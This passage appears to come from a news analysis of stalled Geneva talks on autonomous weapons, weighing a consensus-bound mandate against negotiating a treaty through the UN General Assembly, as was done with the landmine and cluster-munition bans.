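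Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts now have a mandate to produce a text instead of only discussing its elements. But all 128 parties must agree, so any of the countries that blocked binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

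Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and a majority there can act without Russia's consent. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 through separate negotiations. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence what its members buy and what companies are willing to sell, but it would not bind the countries that opposed it in Geneva.
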